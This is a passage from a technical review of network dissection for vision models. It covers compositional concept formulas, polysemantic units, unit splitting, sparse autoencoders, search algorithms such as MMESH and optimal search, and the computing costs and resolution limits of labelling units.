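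The condition for OR also means the search can miss a polysemantic unit. For the invented unit, $i/e$ is 2,500/9,500, or 0.26, so adding "horse" raises the score from 0.20 to 0.23. If horses covered 20,000 pixels instead of 12,000, "lamp OR horse" would score only 0.17. The search would then rank "lamp" higher, although half of the firing pixels would still lie on horses.

A simple control would be to find the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half, where terms that fit only a few images by chance should no longer raise the score. Running the same search on activation masks assigned to the wrong images would show how much of the gain comes from the search alone.

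### Evidence that some formulas are informative

Mu and Andreas compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on inputs where the unit was active. The two were correlated (r = 0.31 with formulas of up to ten concepts), and the correlation grew as the formulas got longer. An effect of length alone would not explain these results. If the extra terms only fitted chance patterns, one would expect them to weaken the correlation.

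They also used formulas to predict errors. One unit that contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole" had a formula that meant water that is not blue. When they coloured the water blue in an image, the prediction changed to "grotto" in several networks. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had examined. These are selected examples, and some depended on the size and position of the pasted object. Still, the igloo example would have been hard to construct from a one-word label.

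The exact wording of a formula deserves less trust. La Rosa and Gilpin compared beam search with an optimal search. Where beam search had missed the best formula, the optimal search raised the average IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 in a ResNet, but the meaning of the formula could change. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset shows one. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the dining room exception only to flowers.

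Longer labels also make units look more distinct. In the layer Mu and Andreas studied, 42 per cent of the labels occurred only once when labels were single concepts, compared with 97 per cent when they were formulas of three concepts. They take this as a sign of considerable specialisation, but with billions of possible formulas for 512 units, even units that behave in nearly the same way would seldom receive identical labels.

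### How many units are polysemantic

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas of ten concepts by hand.

| Judgement | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | towers |
| Unrelated words, but a shared visual pattern | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" (vertical rails) |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
| Polysemantic | 40 | – |

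The 40 polysemantic units are 31 per cent of the sample. Chance variation in a sample of this size is about 8 percentage points either way, but the judgement itself adds more uncertainty. The 28 units in the second row have labels that look just as incoherent as those of a polysemantic unit, and what the words have in common is visible only in the images. If the inspectors missed a shared pattern, they would have counted the unit as polysemantic. Long formulas also raise the count, because a unit is polysemantic if it fires for at least some unrelated concepts, and a ten-concept formula can easily include one.

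The figure refers only to the top 0.5 per cent of activations. La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 units, giving each a separate label of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless all its labels were related, and about 85 per cent were polysemantic. They warn that the evaluation is subjective and the numbers are only indicative.

The share of polysemantic units could jump from 31 to 85 per cent even if weak activations were not much more mixed than strong ones. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31 per cent chance of breaking the pattern, then $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84 per cent, of the units would fail at least once. Real ranges are not independent, but a test that units must pass in all five ranges will always find more polysemantic units.

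It is also unclear how to count default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". In the same kind of network, 93 per cent of the units had one in the lowest activation range. If the inspectors had counted all of these as unrelated to the unit's other labels, no more than about 7 per cent of the units could have passed, but 15 per cent did, so the inspectors must have been lenient with at least some of them. A unit with "street" at high activations and a default label at low ones is not polysemantic in the way the lamp-and-horse unit is.

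### Splitting a polysemantic unit

Another response is to split a polysemantic unit into new units with one concept each, and label those instead. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this, based on the observation that unrelated concepts usually reach a unit through different units in the previous layer.

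One way to find polysemantic units is to start with units that matter to at least two classes. For each class, the method lists how much every unit in the previous layer contributes to the unit's activation on average. If the cosine similarity between two classes' lists is below 0.5, it treats the unit as polysemantic. Two dog breeds would normally activate a unit through the same earlier units, so their lists would be similar. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, unit 1660 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47.

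The next step sorts the unit's inputs into those that serve mainly the first concept ($A$), those that serve mainly the second ($B$), and the rest ($S$). Three new units receive $A + S$, $B + S$ and $S$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third recovers the original sum:

$$(A + S) + (B + S) - S = A + B + S$$

The network's output therefore stays exactly the same. On validation images, the new units had 114 and 125 per cent of the original activation for their own class, and −9 and −21 per cent for the other class. The third unit was almost inactive.

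These figures show that the split separates two classes well, which the procedure was tuned to do on the training images. Hesse and colleagues did not dissect the new units, so they report no IoU scores from before and after the split. Their method also depends on class labels and hand-picked thresholds. It considers only two concepts at a time and would miss a unit that responds to two unrelated objects within the same class.

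*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for class labels. It collects the locations where a unit is most active, calculates how much each earlier unit contributes at each one, and groups locations with similar contributions. The clustering algorithm sets the number of groups. Each group gets its own new unit, and the new units add up exactly to the original.

### Sparse autoencoders

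Sparse autoencoders look for new directions in the whole layer at once, so they can in principle deal with both problems. Most recent work applies them to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. As described in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an autoencoder learns to turn each list into a sparse one. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this form:

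$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the original list for one patch, $f(x)$ is the sparse list, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. In their autoencoders, $f(x)$ has 16,384 entries, called features. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so that most features are zero at any patch. Each feature has a value at every patch, and these values form an activation map, which one can compare with concept masks in the same way as a unit's map.

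### Whether the new directions score better

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) ran the most direct test with dissection's own procedure in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. Because mutually exclusive concepts, such as car and sky, can't apply to the same location, they searched without labels for a rotation of the layer's activation space after which only a few directions fire at each location. They then named the directions using Broden and the dissection procedure.

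They report that several common convolutional networks became more interpretable in this way, on measures that extend the count of unique detectors, one of which covers a range of cut-offs instead of a single one. The method finds at most as many directions as the layer has units, so extra chances to match a concept cannot explain the gain. A well-chosen rotation can evidently improve on the original units, although a random one removed most of AlexNet's detectors in the experiment described earlier.

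Bağcı and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with raw units on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Each method except the raw units produced eight times as many directions as the layer had units. The single-concept score measures how well one concept predicts a direction's activation over the whole probing set. This is similar to dissection but does not use IoU. Coherence measures how similar the images that activate a direction most strongly are to each other. The last column gives the network's ImageNet accuracy when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

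| Directions | Single-concept score | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 10.5 | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 10.8 | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 8.1 | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 26.7 | 47.6 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 33.0 | 51.6 | 81.3% |
| Split units (DUNE) | 34.1 | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The better methods roughly triple the single-concept score, but the first two autoencoders score no better than raw units, so a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee directions that one word can describe. The raw units may also have been an easy baseline, because the tested layer appears to have no activation function on its output, and Godfrey and colleagues found no advantage for single units in such layers. The gain could be smaller in a convolutional layer with ReLU.

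Beattie and colleagues used real concept masks. They trained autoencoders on ImageNet activations from DINOv3, a newer model in the same family, and then looked for the feature that best predicted each ADE20K class. They compared the results with those of three older methods that find directions or groups without labels.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a good match | Purity of the top 16 patches |
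|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

A "good match" is an average precision of at least 0.3. Like dissection's 0.04, this cut-off is a matter of choice. The autoencoder finds more than three times as many classes as the next best method. The number of candidates alone does not explain this, because k-means had as many groups as the autoencoder had features. However, the comparison does not include the model's own units, so it does not show how much one would gain by using the autoencoder instead of dissecting them.

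K-means comes first in the last column and last in the other two. Its strongest patches are pure, but its groups miss most of each class, so someone who judged directions by their top images would have picked the wrong method. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that coherent top images do not establish that a feature influences the model's behaviour. Showing that requires intervening on the feature itself, which Bağcı and colleagues tried with a captioning model. Suppressing their split units for an object such as a cake removed it from the caption and left more of the other objects in place than suppressing raw units did.

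### The vocabulary and the threshold again

Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that naming directions found without labels requires either a dataset with concept annotations or someone to inspect the image patches that activate each direction most strongly. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, so it is no more useful for naming a direction that responds to one than for naming a unit that does. Better directions could even make these gaps in the vocabulary more noticeable, because they may separate things for which nobody has drawn a mask.

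In ordinary dissection, the units of a trained network are fixed, and the probing dataset affects only their labels. With split units or autoencoders, the images also help determine which directions are found. Even with the same images, the directions can vary between runs. When Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, the directions from different runs had an average similarity of 92 per cent for split units and 87 per cent for the Archetypal autoencoder, which was designed to be stable.

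Methods that combine units still need thresholds. Net2Vec applies τ = 0.005 before it combines units, so it discards weaker activations that might have helped. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn each direction and its threshold together, which removes the fixed τ but makes the threshold depend on the training objective.

For a sparse autoencoder, one could count every value above zero as firing, but the size of the activation masks then depends on the user's settings. In Beattie and colleagues' three versions, an average of 379, 64 and 6.5 of the 16,384 features were active at each patch, so the average feature fired on 2.3, 0.4 or 0.04 per cent of the patches. Because of the size limit explained earlier, a feature that fires on 0.04 per cent can pass an IoU cut-off of 0.04 only for concepts that cover less than 1 per cent of the pixels.

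## Computing time, storage and image resolution

Computing time is rarely a reason to avoid ordinary dissection, which only runs the probing images through a trained network. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods, by contrast, have to learn new directions before anyone can label them. Most of the computing time and storage that dissection uses goes to carelessly stored activation maps and searches for formulas.

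### Running the images

Bau and colleagues trained their baseline AlexNet for 300,000 steps of 256 images each, a total of 76.8 million images. A dissection pass through Broden's 63,305 images processes about 1,200 times fewer, and each image takes less computation because no gradients are needed. This made it practical for Zhou and colleagues to compare 27 networks, and for both teams to dissect snapshots of the same network at different stages of training.

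### Storing the activations

The simplest program saves all the activation maps and analyses them afterwards. The table shows how much space this takes for Broden, calculated at 4 bytes per number.

| Layer | Units | Activation map | All activations | Top 0.5 per cent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 256 | 13 by 13 | 11 GB | 55 MB |
| ResNet18, last convolutional layer | 512 | 7 by 7 | 6.4 GB | 32 MB |
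| ResNet-152, last convolutional layer | 2,048 | 7 by 7 | 25 GB | 127 MB |
| An early ResNet-152 layer | 256 | 56 by 56 | 203 GB | 1.0 GB |

Early layers take the most space because their maps have higher resolution. Saving the maps after enlarging them to 224 by 224 pixels would take far more space, about 3.3 terabytes for the AlexNet layer alone.

None of this storage is necessary. The method needs the whole pool of activations only to find each unit's cut value $T_k$, and a program can find it while discarding almost all of them. Each unit in the AlexNet layer outputs about 10.7 million numbers, of which the top 0.5 per cent is 53,493. For each unit, the program keeps a list of the 53,493 highest values so far and drops the lowest whenever a higher one arrives. After the last image, the lowest value on the list is the cut value. In a second pass through the images, the program enlarges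 each map, applies the cut, counts the overlaps and discards the map.

For very fine maps, a random sample is cheaper still. If the program draws $n$ activations from all images and locations, the share of the full pool above the estimated cut has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}$$

When a unit's activation threshold is estimated from 100,000 sampled values with $\tau = 0.005$, the standard error of the share of activations above it is about 0.0002, so the true share will usually lie between 0.0046 and 0.0054. This error is small compared with the range from 0.0025 to 0.04 over which Zhou and colleagues saw labels change. The sample has to spread over many images, because activations from the same image resemble each other.

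Discarding the maps makes it harder to try other thresholds later. A user can instead store the top 4 per cent of values in the first pass, which takes about 440 MB for the AlexNet layer. These values give the cut-off for every τ up to 0.04, and the second pass can count overlaps for several cut-offs at once.

### Counting the overlaps

With 256 units and 1,197 concepts, there are 306,432 unit-concept pairs to score. Comparing every pair on every image would take 19.4 billion mask comparisons. Most concepts are absent from most images, though, and an absent concept adds no overlap. The category sizes given earlier imply that an average Broden image has about 19 labels, so skipping absent concepts leaves about 312 million comparisons, 62 times fewer.

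The program also computes the size of the union of two masks without building it. It counts each concept's pixels once for all units and each unit's firing pixels once per category, then adds the two counts and subtracts the overlap.

La Rosa and colleagues point out that concept areas could speed up ordinary dissection further. The IoU of two masks can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. Once a unit has a score of 0.2 for "lamp", the program can therefore skip every concept whose mask is more than five times as large as the activation mask, or less than a fifth of its size.

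### Searching for formulas

Compositional explanations take much more computing time. La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule gives about 15.4 billion formulas of up to three concepts for the 1,198 Broden concepts in their experiments. They estimate that scoring all of them would take about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. That figure seems much too high, since 15.4 billion formulas at that speed would take about 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years, per unit. The paper's estimate matches the result of applying the 0.005 seconds to each of its $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ elementary operations instead of to each formula. Even at 2.4 years per unit, scoring every formula for a whole layer would be infeasible.

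Beam search skips most of these formulas but still scores tens of thousands. La Rosa and colleagues timed it at more than 60 minutes per unit on a workstation with an RTX 3090 graphics card, while their own search took less than 2 minutes. At these rates, a layer of 512 units would take at least 21 days with beam search and at most about 17 hours with their method. With five activation ranges per unit, the times would rise to at least 107 days and at most about three and a half days.

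The faster search uses a heuristic called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic), which estimates the highest IoU a formula could have before calculating the real one. For each image, it uses four pieces of information:

- the area of each concept mask
- the number of firing pixels in each concept mask
- the smallest rectangle that encloses the concept
- the largest rectangle that fits inside it

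From these it derives the largest possible overlap $\hat I$ and the smallest possible labelled area $\hat S$. If the unit fires on $N$ pixels, the formula's IoU is at most

$$\frac{\hat I}{N + \hat S - \hat I}$$

For "A OR B", the overlap cannot exceed the sum of the overlaps for A and B, or the number of firing pixels if that is smaller. The labelled area is at least that of the larger concept, and it equals the sum of the two areas if the rectangles enclosing A and B do not touch. For "A AND B", the overlap cannot exceed the smaller of their two overlaps, and the inner rectangles can be used to find how much area the concepts must share.

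The lamp-and-horse unit from the previous section shows how this saves work. It fires on 5,000 pixels, half on lamps and half on horses, and "lamp OR horse" has an IoU of 0.23. Suppose the next candidate is "lamp OR sofa", where sofas cover 15,000 pixels and include 300 firing pixels. The overlap is at most 2,800 and the labelled area at least 15,000, so the IoU is at most 2,800 divided by 17,200, or 0.16. This is below 0.23, so the search can reject the formula without combining the lamp and sofa masks.

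La Rosa and colleagues compared versions of the heuristic on 100 units:

| Information used for the estimate | Formulas scored exactly, per unit |
|---|---|
| None (plain beam search) | 39,656 |
| Concept areas | 23,602 |
| Overlaps with the unit | 5,990 |
| Areas, overlaps and rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The standard deviation for MMESH was 712, more than five times the mean, so a few units must have needed thousands of exact scores. A layer's running time can therefore depend heavily on those few units.

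Because the estimate is never too low, the search can skip these formulas and still find the same result as plain beam search with the same settings. But it also has beam search's main weakness, since it never considers a formula whose first concept dropped out of the beam.

### What a guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin's *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a chosen length. The search keeps a list of partial formulas and estimates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of each could reach. It discards a partial formula when its highest possible IoU is below the lowest IoU guaranteed by another. The search starts with rough estimates from dataset totals. It replaces them with image-by-image estimates only when a formula reaches the top of the list, and it calculates an exact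 IoU only for complete formulas.

In its estimates, the search can exactly count the pixels that have only one label, but it can only calculate upper and lower limits for pixels with several. For example, a pixel labelled only "lamp" certainly belongs in "lamp OR horse" and "lamp AND NOT horse", and certainly does not belong in "lamp AND horse".

Four searches were timed on 50 units of a scene-trained ResNet18, again with an RTX 3090. The new beam search uses part of the optimal method's estimates. The hours for a full layer are calculated from these timings.

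| Search | Cityscapes, 25 concepts | ADE20K, 847 concepts | Broden, 1,198 concepts | 512 units on Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam | 2.8 s | 450 s | 5,929 s | 843 hours |
| Beam with MMESH | 10.4 s | 38 s | 102 s | 15 hours |
| New beam | 0.2 s | 12 s | 123 s | 18 hours |
| Optimal | 0.1 s | 91 s | 5,768 s | 820 hours |

The optimal search takes 64 times as long on Broden as on ADE20K, although Broden has only 1.4 times as many concepts. Overlapping labels are probably the reason. The version of ADE20K in this test has no overlaps, so every count is exact. In Broden, every pixel has a colour label, so any pixel that belongs to an object has at least two labels. On Broden, the search had to estimate about 128 million formulas per unit, although it scored only 47 of them exactly.

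On Cityscapes, MMESH is slower than plain beam search because preparing its estimates takes longer than scoring the 700 or so formulas directly. The new beam search's advantage over MMESH grows with formula length. On ADE20K, raising the limit from 3 to 20 concepts increased the new beam search's time from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes per unit, while MMESH's time rose from 0.62 to about 27 minutes. The new beam search can also load masks from disk as needed, whereas MMESH keeps them in memory.

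The same paper measured how often beam search misses the best formula on Broden:

| Network | Units with a different formula | Of these, same IoU but different logic | Average IoU of these units, beam | Average IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Excluding ties in IoU, beam search missed the highest score for about 7, 23 and 28 per cent of units. The gains from finding the highest score are small, and they are least useful where beam search fails most often. In DenseNet161, the affected units have an average IoU of about 0.04, so many would not count as detectors under either search.

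For a single unit, the optimal formula can still be noticeably better than the one beam search finds. For unit 30 in ResNet18, beam search returned three kinds of indoor scene joined by OR, with an IoU of 0.088. The optimal formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", scores 0.100. "Table" alone probably scored too low to stay in the beam, since tables appear in many rooms where the unit does not fire. Beam search cannot recover a concept once it has dropped it.

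La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search on every unit and using the optimal search only on those that turn out to be interpretable. This also avoids the units where the optimal search is slowest.

### Coarse activation maps

More computing time does not fix the low resolution of activation maps. In a 7 by 7 map of a 224 by 224 pixel image, each location corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A bird or door handle may cover less than a tenth of that area.

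Enlargement turns these few numbers into a smooth mask, but it adds no information about the object's outline. Take a location with activation $a$ whose neighbours are all zero. Bilinear interpolation gives it a peak that falls to zero at the neighbours' centres, and the number of pixels above the cut value is

$$1{,}024 \times 4\,(1 - t + t \ln t), \qquad t = \frac{T_k}{a}$$

The size of the activation mask thus depends on how strongly the unit responds, regardless of the object's size. The table gives the highest possible IoU on a single image for two small objects.

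| Activation relative to the cut value | Firing pixels | Object of 8 by 8 pixels | Object of 16 by 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 88 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 2 times | 628 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 5 times | 1,958 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A unit that responds more strongly to a tiny object can therefore get a lower score for it. In the bottom row, a perfect detector of 8-pixel objects would fail the cut-off of 0.04. Real scores add up pixels over all images, so large examples of a concept can make up for small ones, but this doesn't help if the concept is always small.

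The resolution of activation maps also affects comparisons between networks. The last convolutional layer has 196 locations per image in VGG-16 but only 49 in ResNet, which puts ResNet's units at a disadvantage on small objects. ResNet still has the most unique detectors, which suggests that its greater width outweighs the effect of its coarser maps.

Misalignment adds a smaller error when a unit is not centred in its receptive field, one of the biases that Zhou and colleagues list. If a mask has exactly the right shape but sits $s$ pixels to one side of a square object of width $w$, the IoU is

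$$\frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

Shifting a mask by 4 pixels lowers its intersection over union (IoU) from 1 to 0.88 for an object 64 pixels wide, and to 0.33 for one 8 pixels wide. An error of a few pixels is small compared with the 32-pixel spacing between locations in the activation map, and it matters little for most concepts.

Dissecting an earlier layer gives finer maps, though its units tend to detect simpler things. Larger input images also give finer maps, and convolutional layers accept them without retraining. Doubling the width and height to 448 pixels gives a 14 by 14 map but takes four times the computation and storage. Objects also appear twice as large as they did in training, so the units may respond differently.

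A user can measure how much resolution limits each concept by shrinking the concept mask to a 7 by 7 grid, enlarging it again, and finding the threshold that gives the highest IoU with the original mask. If the highest IoU for "door handle" is only 0.1, then 0.06 is a good score for a unit on that concept.

### Vision transformers

La Rosa and Gilpin's search works on binary masks, whatever kind of network produced them. The difficulty with a vision transformer is converting its activations into a mask, which they say may need further research. Their experiments use only convolutional networks.

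Network dissection can be applied to a transformer by arranging its patches in their original positions. A transformer that divides a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels represents each patch as a list of numbers, and each position in the list gives a 14 by 14 grid across the image. This grid can be enlarged and scored like any activation map. With 768 numbers per patch, a common size, storing one layer's activations for Broden would take about 38 GB.

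A patch's position in a transformer is weaker evidence of what its activation responds to than a position in a convolutional layer, where each activation depends on a limited receptive field. In a transformer, each patch can draw information from every other patch, so a high value over a wall could reflect a lamp across the room. Many transformers also have an extra list of numbers that represents the whole image and has no position in the grid. One could test a label by hiding the rest of the image, as La Rosa and colleagues did for convolutional units.

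### The public code

The project page by Bau and colleagues links to the original code and, since September 2020, to a newer repository with the methods from their 2020 paper. These two versions and the lighter *NetDissect Lite* can give different scores, so anyone reporting results should say which version they used and with what settings.

Broden is available with the original code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. La Rosa and colleagues released code for MMESH, and La Rosa and Gilpin released code for the optimal search.

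Software from 2017 may not run with current libraries. After making any repairs, a user can compare their results with the project page, which lists thirty units by number with their scores. For example, unit 924 in ResNet's last convolutional layer should have an IoU of 0.293 if the user has the same trained network.

### The cost of dissecting one layer

Suppose a user wants to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 with Broden, on one RTX 3090. The first two rows below assume speeds of 500 images and 100 billion pixel comparisons per second. The other rows use La Rosa and Gilpin's timings. The price assumes the card rents for 50 cents an hour.

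| Task | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes through the images | 4 minutes | 4 cents |
| Scores for 612,864 pairs of units and concepts | 5 minutes | 4 cents |
| Three-concept formulas, beam with MMESH | 15 hours | $7 |
| Optimal formulas for 200 interpretable units | 320 hours | $160 |
| Optimal formulas for all 512 units | 820 hours | $410 |

Finding one-word labels would take about ten minutes with an efficient program. A slow program that loads images one at a time might take hours, but would still finish within a day. The estimate for 200 units is probably too high, because the average time per unit includes uninterpretable units, which take longer to search. Each unit can be searched independently, so four cards could finish the 200 in a little over three days. If Broden did not suit the network and people had to outline the concepts in 10,000 new images, the work would take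 15,000 hours, 18 times as long as the optimal search for the whole layer.
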